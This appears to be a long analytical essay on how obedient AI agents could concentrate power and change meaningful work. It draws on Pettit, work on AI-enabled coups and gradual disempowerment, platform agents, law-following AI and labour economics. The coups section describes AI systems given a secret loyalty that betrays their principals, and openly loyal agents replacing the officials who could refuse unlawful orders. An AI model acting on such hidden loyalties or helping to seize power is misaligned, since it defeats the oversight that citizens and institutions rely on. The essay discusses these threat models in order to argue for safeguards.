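The bank has power over the sawmill because its decision about the loan changes what the mill can do. One party has power over another to the extent that it can change the other's options or get the other to do something it otherwise wouldn't. Much of this power is harmless. For example, an employer sets the working hours, but someone who dislikes them can usually look for another job.

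In a 1997 book on republicanism, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that some power is objectionable even if nobody uses it. In his terms, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, unchecked. A standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives a harsh order. Pettit argues that the slave is still unfree, because his whole life depends on the master's mood and he has every reason to flatter the master. Defining freedom as only the absence of interference would count the slave as free despite this dependence.

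Suppose one benevolent company runs the agents that everyone in a country uses to shop, find work and deal with officials. The agents do exactly what their users ask, at a fair price, and the company has never interfered with anyone. But its directors could double the price tomorrow or cut off a critic. If users have no other agent to turn to and no court would hear their complaint, the company already dominates them, in Pettit's sense.

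Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, hold that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a company that will almost certainly behave well takes away almost no freedom. But that probability can change suddenly, since the company could be sold or its directors replaced, and users don't choose the directors. A user who can switch agents in an afternoon doesn't have to estimate how well the directors will behave. Pettit and his critics can therefore both want checks on the company, even if they disagree about whether it has wronged anyone yet.

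### The dependence argument

Faithful agents could also concentrate power in a way that doesn't involve controlling anyone else's agent. Someone who owns enough of them may stop needing other people. The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and owners have needed many people to cooperate with them, by working, paying taxes, running offices and fighting.
2. People who can withhold something that a ruler or owner needs have leverage.
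3. Agents that reliably obey can replace much of this cooperation.
4. So people's leverage falls as agents become more reliable.

Reliability matters because an agent that often makes mistakes needs supervisors, and supervisors can refuse to help. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) note in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that a president's orders have always passed through officials whose own judgement could slow or stop them. If obedient agents ran large parts of the administration or the army, they write, a leader could wield those institutions "like an exoskeleton".

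For example, suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten posts, and the holder of any post can stop it. Each human official has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others, and each agent always obeys.

| Officials | Agents | Chance that the order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11% |
| 8 | 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 64% |
| 0 | 10 | 100% |

Replacing the first two officials adds only six percentage points, while replacing the last two adds 36. A government could automate most of its offices before anyone noticed how much depended on the remaining officials. Real officials also influence one another, so one refusal might lead to several more, or a few compliant colleagues might lead the rest to comply.

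### Coups, neglect and drift

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this reasoning to AI-enabled coups in a 2025 report. Coups have needed soldiers and officials to take part, or at least to stand aside. The report describes three ways AI could remove this need. A leader could replace them with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone at a developer could give its systems a secret loyalty that would persist after other organisations deployed them. Or a small group could have sole access to the most capable systems.

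Obedience alone makes an agent openly loyal, whereas a secretly loyal agent betrays the principal who thinks it works for them. Better testing could therefore reduce the danger of secret loyalty, but an openly loyal army would pass every test of reliability. The report also adds to the dependence argument that power could be seized quickly. A coup needs agents only in the armed forces and a few key offices, so it could happen while most people still had jobs and their employers still needed them.

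In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how AI could concentrate power without a coup, and perhaps without anyone breaking the law. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people produce taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power through votes or revolt. A government that lived on revenue from AI would have less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine compare it to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. As a warning sign that anyone could check, they suggest taxes on AI companies reaching a share of government revenue similar to oil's, which is about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of OECD governments' revenue on average in 2022.

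*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without anyone planning it, and that even those in charge may lose it. People influence institutions explicitly, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. The economy makes what people want largely because people earn the money. If AI did the work, firms and states that kept people in charge would lose to rivals that didn't. Losses of human influence would also reinforce each other, since companies could use their growing wealth to shape the laws that might have restrained them.

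Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have less and less say over the direction of the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The paper concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

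But part of that account fits badly with faithful agents. Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power may pass to AI systems themselves, but an agent that always does what its owner asks will stop when told to. The owner may still be afraid to stop it, because a competitor would take the business. The owner then loses real choice, though competition between human managers already causes a mild form of this loss. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

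### Whether people would lose their leverage

Oil states provide some evidence on whether people's leverage over their rulers is mainly economic, because those rulers can pay for the state without taxing many people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each was poor when a long-serving autocrat took over in the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

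Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generous public services to the threat of revolt, which led its rulers to try to win people over. So people can have leverage even when the government doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that leverage from the threat of revolt would last. A government with advanced AI could detect plots early and defeat an uprising with drones, and a regime that has bought off its people can always return to repression.

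Norway is a more hopeful case. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it now has a fund worth over $300,000 for each resident. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Votes and courts can apparently survive some loss of citizens' economic leverage. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and every other oil state has also needed officials and soldiers, so these cases test only part of the dependence argument.

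Drago and Laine may also overstate how much people's treatment depends on their leverage. They write that powerful organisations do not care about people out of the goodness of their hearts. But two of the three reasons they give for modern states coming to treat people better are moral change since the Enlightenment and greater wealth. Economic leverage doesn't explain why rich countries spend large sums on severely disabled people who will never repay the cost in taxes and are too few to decide elections.

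Pensioners get a good deal from many governments because they vote, and a candidate needs votes however rich the treasury is. That leverage could survive agents taking over people's work, but only if a leader who loses still has to leave. When one tries to stay, soldiers, officials and judges can stop obeying him. If agents held those posts and kept obeying, the election could take place on schedule and change nothing. This is why Kulveit and colleagues expect democratic procedures to persist formally but mean less.

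Votes and courts are already under pressure, and agents have contributed little to it. Lazar and Cuéllar report that 2.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people (28%) lived in democracies in 2024, down from 3.9 billion of 7.5 billion (52%) in 2016. Much of the fall comes from India, which the political scientists who produced the figures stopped classifying as a democracy.

### Agents in everyone's hands

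The dependence argument mostly assumes that rulers and large companies own the agents. If ordinary people had good ones too, agents could spread power instead. Drago and Laine use bronze and iron to show how much access to a technology affects who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later equipped whole armies of ordinary soldiers, and power became less concentrated.

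Lazar and Cuéllar think AI might turn out more like iron. Writing in September 2025, they noted that many companies could train leading models, that the cost of running them was falling quickly, and that several manufacturers made suitable chips. Citizens don't need the very best model, only a good one that is cheap and easy to get. They describe three things such agents could do:

- As "cognitive prosthetics", agents could help people act on their long-term goals and find reliable information, without a platform deciding what they see.
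- As shields, they could protect people from surveillance, manipulation and cyberattacks.
- As advocates, they could help someone answer an abusive lawsuit, or represent a community that has too few staff to attend every hearing.

Agents could also make it easier for people to organise. Five hundred tenants of one landlord rarely act together, because comparing leases and agreeing on demands takes many evenings. Their agents could do most of that work in an hour. But the tenants have leverage only because the landlord needs their rent. Agents make that leverage easier to use, but they can't replace it if the landlord stops needing the rent.

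The comparison with iron has a similar weakness. Iron weapons spread power partly because rulers needed many people to carry them, whereas a company with enough computing power can run a million agents without needing a person for each one. Lazar and Cuéllar accept that more computing power may produce better results and expect large AI companies to grow richer. American employers pay over $12.5 trillion a year in wages, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta together took in about $2 trillion in 2024. If these five companies captured a sixth of those wages, their revenue would double.

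They also set limits on what citizens should delegate. An agent may accurately report a minority's views at a public meeting, but the members of that minority still haven't taken part. People who lose a vote also need to see how the decision was made in order to accept it, which is hard when the decision depends on a system that few can understand.

### Whose agent it is

Even if everyone has an agent, much depends on who controls it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agent. A "platform agent" is controlled by a company that runs a platform or hopes to. It works like an online marketplace, which stands between buyers and sellers, serves its own interests and largely decides what each side can see and do. An "agent advocate" works like a lawyer representing one client. It acts only for its user and perhaps runs on the user's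 own device or a private encrypted server.

A platform's agent can be reliable and still give the platform power. Suppose someone asks it for a kettle that costs under $40 and will arrive by Friday. Twenty kettles qualify, and the agent always picks one from a seller that pays the platform a commission. The agent has done what the user asked, but over millions of purchases, these choices let the platform decide which kettle makers survive.

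Kapoor and colleagues expect such agents to be harder to leave than today's platforms. A guest who likes a holiday flat can book the next stay directly with the owner, but someone whose agent handles everything may never learn who the owner is. An agent that has spent years learning its user's habits will also serve that user better than a new one could. The training that stops an agent from helping criminals could also make it enforce the platform's own rules, even illegitimate ones.

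Kapoor and colleagues write that two parties who depend on each other are subject to the "arbitrary power" of a self-interested go-between if they can deal only through it, but not if each has its own representative. Being subject to such power is close to Pettit's idea of domination.

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been fighting over whether a shopper may use an outside agent in a marketplace. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can buy things on Amazon for its user. The fight became public in November 2025, and in August 2026 Perplexity got an injunction against the agent overturned, according to Campbell (2026), in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* explains that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought Amazon was unlikely to win its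 claim under computer hacking laws. The central reason, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, is that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site when the agent visits it.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling covers only the temporary ban, and Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted in August that the lawsuit itself would continue.

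The court treats the agent much as Kapoor and colleagues treat a representative, as an extension of the person it shops for. That doesn't make Perplexity's agent an advocate. Perplexity has its own investors and commercial partners, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that companies trying to unseat a platform have the same incentives as the platform. The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to keep its site usable by agents. Amazon's complaint about recklessness would be a good reason to exclude an agent that made costly mistakes, but a weaker reason to exclude a reliable one.

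### Who could take the safeguards away

Engineers have proposed several ways to keep agents from concentrating power. Pettit's idea suggests checking whether the most powerful party can remove each safeguard whenever it likes. If it can, everyone else still depends on that party's goodwill.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that refuse unlawful orders | The developer, or a government with its own copy of the model | Outside tests of the version in use, and a rule that changes need a legislature's consent |
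| Models that anyone can download | The developer, for future versions | Several rival publishers, or public models with protected funding |
| Interoperability, so that outside agents can work with a platform | The platform, by blocking agents or redesigning its site | A competition regulator that can act quickly |

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that agents do this before giving them any official power, and that agents should obey the law even when told not to. Such agents would be less obedient than the faithful agents assumed so far, because they would refuse some of their principals' requests. In the example of the ten posts, ten human officials stop the unlawful order 89% of the time, while ten law-following agents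 would stop it every time, provided they could recognise that it was unlawful.

A leader could get around law-following agents by changing the law first. Lazar and Cuéllar describe how elected leaders such as Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary used legal methods to weaken courts and other checks on their power. Law-following agents would enforce the new laws as faithfully as the old ones, whereas a human official can refuse an order that is lawful but wrong. Developers could train agents to refuse on grounds of conscience as well, but then whoever decided what the agents should refuse would have a veto over an elected government.

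The training also might not last. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can durably build legal compliance into agents. Supporters of law-following AI are also cautious, calling it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

Downloadable models are harder to take away, because once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), nobody can recall every copy. But an old copy becomes less useful as other people's models improve. Kapoor and colleagues point out that access to the best open models depends on a few technology executives and, for Chinese models, on the Communist Party. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. Many people would also have to rent computers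 to run a capable agent, and a cloud company could refuse them.

Kapoor and colleagues want democracies to provide public models and affordable computing power. This would protect people better from companies than from their own government, which could cut the funding or decide what the public model refuses to do. Open weights can also undermine agents meant to follow the law, because anyone with some skill and a copy of the model can train it to stop refusing. A country might reasonably want open models for its citizens and tightly controlled ones for its police and army.

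Interoperability needs the most outside help, because the company that has to provide it loses by doing so. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that regulators could forbid platforms from blocking users' agents, and perhaps require them to offer a direct software connection. They compare this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Rules on data portability could let people take their records to a new agent, although what the old agent had learned about them might be harder to move.

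A market full of independent agents would also need a way to keep out fraudulent ones. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials, which would show that an agent meets minimum standards, and clearinghouses, which would watch transactions for collusion and fraud. They don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do a single job. Even so, a body that could withhold credentials could shut users out of the market, so users would need a right to appeal its decisions to someone else.

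Lazar and Cuéllar think strengthening courts, parliaments and other democratic institutions is more urgent than finding any technical fix. Most of what could stop someone from removing the safeguards is the work of a legislature, a court or a regulator, which supports their view. If the dependence argument is even partly right, these bodies will be easiest to strengthen while governments still need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

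## Whether agents can be designed to leave people meaningful work

Agents can change a job without eliminating it. Suppose the furniture company keeps its buyer after all, at her old salary. She used to judge timber and haggle with mills she had known for years. Now she watches a purchasing agent that never makes a mistake, and she signs its orders. An engineer who wanted to leave her better work would have to know what made her old work good, and philosophers disagree about that.

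### Four accounts of meaningful work

- Achievement: work is meaningful when people bring about something valuable through their own effort and skill, as the buyer does when she finds walnut during a shortage.
- Practice: the most meaningful work never finishes, and the people who do it keep working out what doing it well means. A teacher can finish a lesson but not teaching.
- Autonomy: work is meaningful when people use their own judgement and decide how to do it.
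- Fellowship: work is meaningful when people make something together and recognise one another's part in it.

In *AI Agents and Solidarity at Work*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Juri Viehoff describes a case that helps distinguish these accounts. An engineer has worked for years with a small group of colleagues. Some retire, others move elsewhere in the firm, and agents take their places until the engineer works alone. The engineer's role stays the same, and we can suppose that the pay and tasks do too.

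| Account | Has the engineer lost anything? |
|---|---|
| Achievement | Apparently not: the problems are as hard as before, and the engineer still solves them |
| Practice | Perhaps: fewer people are left to argue with about what good engineering is |
| Autonomy | No, as long as the engineer still decides how to do the tasks |
| Fellowship | Yes |

Viehoff thinks the engineer has lost solidarity, which takes two forms at work. Productive solidarity exists when people make something they all value and see one another's contributions as essential, as in a newsroom or a surgical team. Labour solidarity exists when people who depend on wages recognise common interests and act on them, for instance by striking. He argues that an agent can provide neither because it has no needs or feelings, can't share in a success and can't help organise a protest.

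If the engineer's loss is real, the meaning of work must depend on more than achievement and autonomy. But the loss probably matters more to some engineers than to others. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India and classified workers by what mainly attaches them to their jobs. For a third it was the work itself, such as its purpose or the chance to learn. For 26% it was pay and benefits, for 23% community and for 17% status. These shares were similar at all income levels and in white-collar and blue-collar jobs, so a developer can't assume that warehouse staff care only about pay, or that one design will suit everyone in an office.

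Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe an earlier study in which people tended to find working with another person more motivating and meaningful than working with AI, whatever the task. In another study, people found their work more meaningful when they saw the AI as a teammate and less so when they saw it as a superior.

Developers can influence how meaningful the work feels by changing an agent's role. Viehoff would presumably reply that an engineer who feels accompanied by software still has no colleagues. An agent can also disrupt fellowship among the people who remain. Among the workers Lee and colleagues interviewed, systems that directed work displaced the social arrangements through which people had negotiated tasks and learned from one another.

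### The achievement gap

Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation creates "achievement gaps". They meant roughly the reverse of a responsibility gap: a good result for which no worker deserves the credit. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, sets out their argument before criticising it. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Achievement is an important part of meaningful work.
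2. The worth of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how far the person caused it, how much effort it cost and whether the person acted voluntarily.
3. Automation tends to lower the value of what people produce, the effort they put in and their part in causing the result.
4. So automation tends to make work less meaningful.

Danaher's *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless* presents a similar worry to general readers. He thinks people exaggerate the threat of mass unemployment and overlook how technology intrudes on the parts of a job that give it purpose.

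The argument applies more strongly to people who supervise agents as those agents become more reliable. A reviewer who catches two or three of an agent's mistakes a day can take credit for that, but the furniture company would receive the same timber at the same price if its buyer stayed at home.

Scripter replies that Danaher and Nyholm could be making either of two claims. The first is that some achievements will disappear, which is plausible but may not matter much if others replace them. The second is that people will have fewer chances of achievement overall. That would be serious, but it depends on the premise that automation will eliminate more work suited to achievement than it creates. Scripter argues that Danaher and Nyholm have not established this premise, since automation may make new achievements possible and people may swap one kind of achievement for another.

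*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks became more specialised and better paid because their remaining tasks needed more expertise, while inventory clerks became less specialised and worse paid. So it matters whether automation removes the easy or the hard part of a job, and a company can ask this before it buys an agent. However, pay and specialisation are only rough signs of achievement, and the new work may go to someone other than the person who lost the old work. If the furniture company hires an analyst to set the agent's purchasing strategy, that does not make up for what the buyer lost.

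One of Danaher and Nyholm's examples of a threatened achievement is a warehouse worker who collects orders along a route that an algorithm has planned and doesn't dare to depart from it. Scripter finds this example odd, because collecting boxes was never much of an achievement. He agrees that something is wrong but calls it an autonomy gap, because the worker has become subservient to a machine. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) cites research by Holm and Lorenz, who found that workers at every skill level lost autonomy when companies used AI to give orders.

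To restore achievement, an engineer would have to find the warehouse worker something harder to do, but to restore autonomy, it could be enough to have the software suggest a route and let the worker ignore it without penalty.

Language models now do many tasks whose steps nobody has written down. This makes it less convincing to claim, as supporters of the practice account sometimes do, that the most meaningful work can't be automated. They argue that a machine can follow a procedure only if someone has defined the steps, while people who take part in a practice keep redefining them. But the account still suggests a useful test of a design, which is whether the buyer can change the criteria the purchasing agent uses to rank mills. If she can revise them as she learns more about timber, she still has a practice, even though the agent places the orders. If she can't, she has lost her part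 in deciding what good buying is.

### Which tasks people would hand over

Engineers can ask workers which tasks they would like to keep. Two studies published in 2026 asked this about particular tasks instead of whole jobs. Both use the same sample of 202 American workers, so neither independently confirms the other. The workers rated 171 mostly computer-based tasks they knew well.

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared tasks by their exposure to AI. A task is exposed if current or near-term systems could plausibly do it or speed it up substantially. They measured exposure with a patent-based index and counted tasks in its top quarter as exposed. Workers associated exposed tasks more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and associated less exposed tasks more with emotional awareness, relationships and meeting people in person.

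*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) used 620 ratings to study pointless tasks. Each rating had a pointlessness score that combined answers to five statements adapted from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", such as that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing the task. When the score was one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to have AI do the whole task was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought AI would need less human help with such tasks.

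The same person could feel quite differently about two parts of a job. One nurse rated interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful but recording patients' vital signs as less meaningful. Across the sample, processing loan applications scored among the most pointless tasks and planning fundraising events among the least.

Together, the surveys suggest that workers want to hand over pointless tasks, while AI is more likely to reach tasks they value. These findings are compatible because what people want to hand over can differ from what the technology can do. For example, a charity worker who plans events and fills in compliance forms would gladly give the forms to an agent, but inventors may have put more effort into software that generates ideas for events. Her employer might then buy that software and leave her with the forms.

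Exposure doesn't mean she will lose the planning, though. The software might speed up the dull parts and leave her to choose among the ideas. The index counts patents rather than what employers buy, and some tasks had ratings from only three workers. Ranjit and colleagues also used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. The models' agreement with people was only moderate to high, so the human ratings are better evidence.

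Developers may be aiming at the wrong tasks partly because of how they measure progress. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) matched the questions in OLMES, a collection of tests for language models, to 24 kinds of work activity and to data on what workers want from AI. Between 27% and 29% of the collection's weight fell on high-value activities where workers want little or no AI, and far less on activities where they welcome it. Testing models on compliance forms and record-keeping instead would give developers a reason to improve them at those tasks. The change would be technical, but someone would have to persuade developers to adopt the new tests.

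### What designers can change

Workers and developers also disagree about how AI should behave. Ranjit and colleagues asked 197 developers which traits they would design into systems that help with the same tasks. The developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination, while workers preferred systems that are straightforward, tolerant and practical. Both groups wanted personalised systems. Most of the developers were engineers in software, data, IT infrastructure or AI, though they may not be the ones who decide how commercial agents behave. Still, engineers could correct this kind of mismatch fairly easily by asking users what they prefer before building a system.

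Giving workers what they ask for can have side effects. Ghosh and colleagues describe a field study by Waardenburg of a company that automated its simplest customer service tasks. The employees' remaining work involved more emotional support, and they found it more meaningful. But they were less satisfied in one respect, because the easy tasks had let them rest between difficult ones. An agent could leave some simple enquiries to people, or send them fewer hard ones in a row. But if the manager wants employees to spend every minute on hard cases, changing the agent's settings won't give them a rest.

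Ghia and colleagues add that a task can feel pointless and still serve a purpose, such as keeping an organisation accountable. A reliable agent could do such a task and preserve its benefits. This is probably the best case for agents as a source of meaningful work, since the charity would still have its compliance forms completed and the employee would have more time for events. But her employer could instead cut her hours or give her a colleague's forms to check.

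### Whether a better design survives competition

Suppose the purchasing agent comes in two versions. One chooses a mill and gives the buyer an order to sign. The other collects information about the mills and leaves her to choose and negotiate, which costs the company $10,000 a year more. A rival that uses the cheaper version can charge less for its furniture.

Competition need not eliminate the better job, even if it costs the company $10,000 more. If the buyer would accept $12,000 less in salary to have that job, she and the company can both gain by choosing it. If she would give up only $6,000, someone else has to cover the remaining $4,000. On this view, the market already leaves people with as much meaningful work as they are willing to pay for. This is a serious objection to protecting meaningful work by law, but it assumes that employers and workers can make every bargain that would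 benefit them both.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) describes one reason agents might not leave people meaningful work. An employer often can't see how carefully someone works, only whether the result is good. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier, and they cite studies of writing and customer support in which AI helped weaker workers most.

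An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. Careful work always produces something worth $100, but for the worker the effort is as bad as losing $15. Careless work is only as bad as losing $10, but it succeeds 80% of the time. If the employer pays only for success, care raises her chance of being paid by 20 percentage points. Her pay must therefore be $25 to make the extra effort worthwhile, since 20% of $25 equals the $5 difference. The employer keeps $75, and she is $10 better off after subtracting her effort. If the employer instead paid her $10 for careless work, it would keep only $70 on average.

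AI then reduces the cost of careful work to $13 and of careless work to $6. The difference grows from $5 to $7, so the employer must now pay $35 to make care worthwhile for the worker, which leaves it $65. Paying $6 for careless work leaves it $74 on average, so it switches to the worse job. The worker's gain falls from $10 to nothing, and the employer earns $1 less than before AI. Careful work with AI would have created $87 of value for the two of them, compared with $74 from careless work. They can't simply agree to go without AI if the worker can use it unnoticed.

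In this example, the employer would keep the careful job if the worker could gain more than $9 elsewhere, because the employer would then have to match that amount even for careless work. Fahn and colleagues conclude that policies which improve workers' alternatives, such as unemployment benefits, can make the economy more efficient as well as help workers. But their mechanism depends on AI being better at passable work than at careful work. The mechanism would matter less if agents were reliable enough to do the careful part too, though the worker might then have no job of either kind.

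An employer may have a motive to automate tasks because people enjoy them. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) considers hourly contracts that set a minimum time for each task but can't stop workers from adding unpaid time to their favourites. A furniture designer whose contract specifies two hours of sketching might sketch for four. In the model, the extra hours don't reduce the company's wage bill, and automating the task is a way to limit them. A salary that covers the whole mix of tasks would remove this distortion without any change to the agent.

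### How an invention can make a job worse

Another model by the same economist explains how an agent could damage a job that it never takes over. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) concerns people who value both making something useful and knowing that the result depends on them. The argument has five steps:

1. When a machine could credibly do the work, people no longer feel as necessary, even if their employer keeps them.
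2. The job is then worth less to them. If wages adjust fully, the employer has to pay more to keep them. If wages adjust only partly, the workers bear some of the loss.
3. Higher pay makes the machine a better buy by comparison.
4. So a developer can gain by demonstrating its machine in public before licensing it to employers.
5. The developer doesn't pay for the lost meaning, so an invention can be profitable and still leave people worse off overall.

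Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the buyer's work is worth $400 a day to the furniture company. She earns $200 a day and also values knowing that the company depends on her, which is worth $40 a day to her. Together, these make the job exactly as good as her best alternative. An agent could do the same work but would cost $220 a day to run, so the company has no reason to want it. Developing and demonstrating the agent costs the equivalent of $5 a day.

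After the demonstration, the buyer knows that the company could replace her. She would now need $240 a day to stay, and the company would make $160 a day by keeping her. If it used the agent instead, it would make $180 a day before any licence fee, so the developer can charge up to $20 a day.

| Per day | Before the demonstration | Afterwards, if the company keeps the buyer | Afterwards, if the company licenses the agent |
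|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Wage or running cost | $200 | $240 | $220 |
| Licence fee | $0 | $0 | $20 |
| Company's profit | $200 | $160 | $160 |
| Developer's profit | $0 | −$5 | $15 |
| Buyer's gain over her best alternative | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $200 | $155 | $175 |

The developer makes $15 a day, but the total falls by $25. After the demonstration, licensing the agent is better than keeping the buyer, so nobody makes a mistake at that point. The demonstration caused the damage by making the buyer's work less valuable to her without improving the agent. Gans calls this a "meaning externality", by analogy with pollution.

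Wages correct only part of this problem. When they adjust fully, they protect the buyer, but the company bears the loss and the developer gains a customer. If a contract fixes her pay at $200, the company makes $200 by keeping her and doesn't want the agent. She then loses the whole $40 a day, if changing jobs would cost her more. Her salary and tasks would be unchanged, so employment statistics would not reveal the loss. To correct the developer's decision, someone would have to charge the developer the $40. It would then lose $25 a day by going ahead, which equals the fall in the total.

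Gans distinguishes a machine's quality from its salience, or how prominent it is in people's minds. Better quality improves output, whereas salience alone only weakens human work. If the agent cost $150 a day to run instead of $220, using it would raise the total to $245, even though the buyer would no longer feel needed. Reliability therefore makes an agent more useful but also a more credible replacement. A buyer still knows that her company needs her if it relies on her to catch an agent's mistakes.

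There is some evidence that salience matters, though it doesn't show how much. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 24 workers in early 2024 about their jobs and a future with AI. Those in IT and healthcare expected their social image to suffer because other people would wrongly assume AI did most of their work. Waiters and other service workers expected working with AI to raise their status. Economists can't say whether real inventions resemble this example until they measure how much people would pay to feel necessary.

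Charging developers for demonstrations would also be a strange policy, because employers and workers need to know what agents can do, and a worker who learns early that an agent could replace her has time to retrain. The model is more useful as a warning against judging automation only by profits and job losses.

### Bargaining, ownership and working time

If paying for better jobs puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, its workers and its rivals' workers can bargain together. A union agreement could require every furniture maker to use the version of the purchasing agent that leaves choosing and negotiating to a person. Companies covered by the agreement could then no longer undercut each other by using the cheaper version, though foreign companies outside it might still undercut them. Engineers would still have to build an agent that supports a buyer well, because a bad one would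 leave her with neither skilled work nor useful help.

A union that wins high wages but no say over agents may make its members more attractive to replace. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, find that automation targets jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* points out that collective action becomes less powerful once workers have lost their skills, because an employer can replace them more easily. Workers may therefore need to bargain over an agent's design before the company installs it.

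Worker ownership would change who makes the choice. If the furniture company's employees owned it, they could decide that the better job was worth $10,000 a year of their own profits. But they would still have to sell chairs at the market price, and some of them might prefer the money.

Working-time rules could protect fellowship. Suppose ten people in the company's design office each work 40 hours a week, and agents take over a fifth of the work. The remaining 320 hours could employ eight people for 40 hours or all ten for 32. With the shorter week, nobody would lose a colleague. But if weekly pay stayed the same, the workers would take the whole gain as free time, and the company would have no reason to pay for the agents. A rule that companies would accept probably has to divide the gain between the company and its workers.

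Governments also influence these choices through taxes. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) notes that the American corporate tax code treats spending on machinery more favourably than spending on workers' training. Treating the two equally would remove one reason to choose the agent that requires the least skill from its buyer, though it wouldn't guarantee anyone a better job.

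### Finding these goods outside work

Designing agents to leave people meaningful work may be unnecessary, because people can find meaning elsewhere. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, discusses two versions of this objection. The milder one is that people can find achievement, community and status in sports, families, hobbies and voluntary work. Danaher goes further, arguing that most work is bad for most people and that automation could free them for better activities.

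In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman (2026) thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that a world without needed work would lose something of value. But he doesn't think such a world would be worse overall. He argues that most jobs are worse than philosophers tend to suppose, and that it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease and need because nobody could be a hero any more.

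Jacobs's survey gives this view some support. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their current salary. The typical worker who worked mainly for the pay would leave for 70% of their salary, compared with 80% for the typical worker who valued the work itself. But 20% of all workers would stay even if offered 120%.

People's plans for their time also varied with what they valued about work. Of those attached mainly to pay, 79% would turn to leisure or travel. Of those who valued the work itself, 57% would volunteer or care for others, which suggests they could pursue some of the same purposes without a job. Of those who cared most about status, 55% would start a business or look for another job, which may be difficult if agents do most of the work.

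Jacobs, who works partly at Google DeepMind, concludes that a basic income may be necessary but could fail to replace what people lose. The question was hypothetical and asked about leaving by choice. Someone who accepts such an offer can still believe her employer wanted her, unlike someone whose employer has replaced her with an agent. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, Susskind (2023) observes that the link between work and meaning varies greatly between people, which matters when governments choose between a basic income and guaranteed jobs. A basic income would suit most of the people who would travel, while some of the 20% might prefer a job. But a guaranteed job would not give them much meaning if they knew an agent could do it better and the government had created it to keep them busy.

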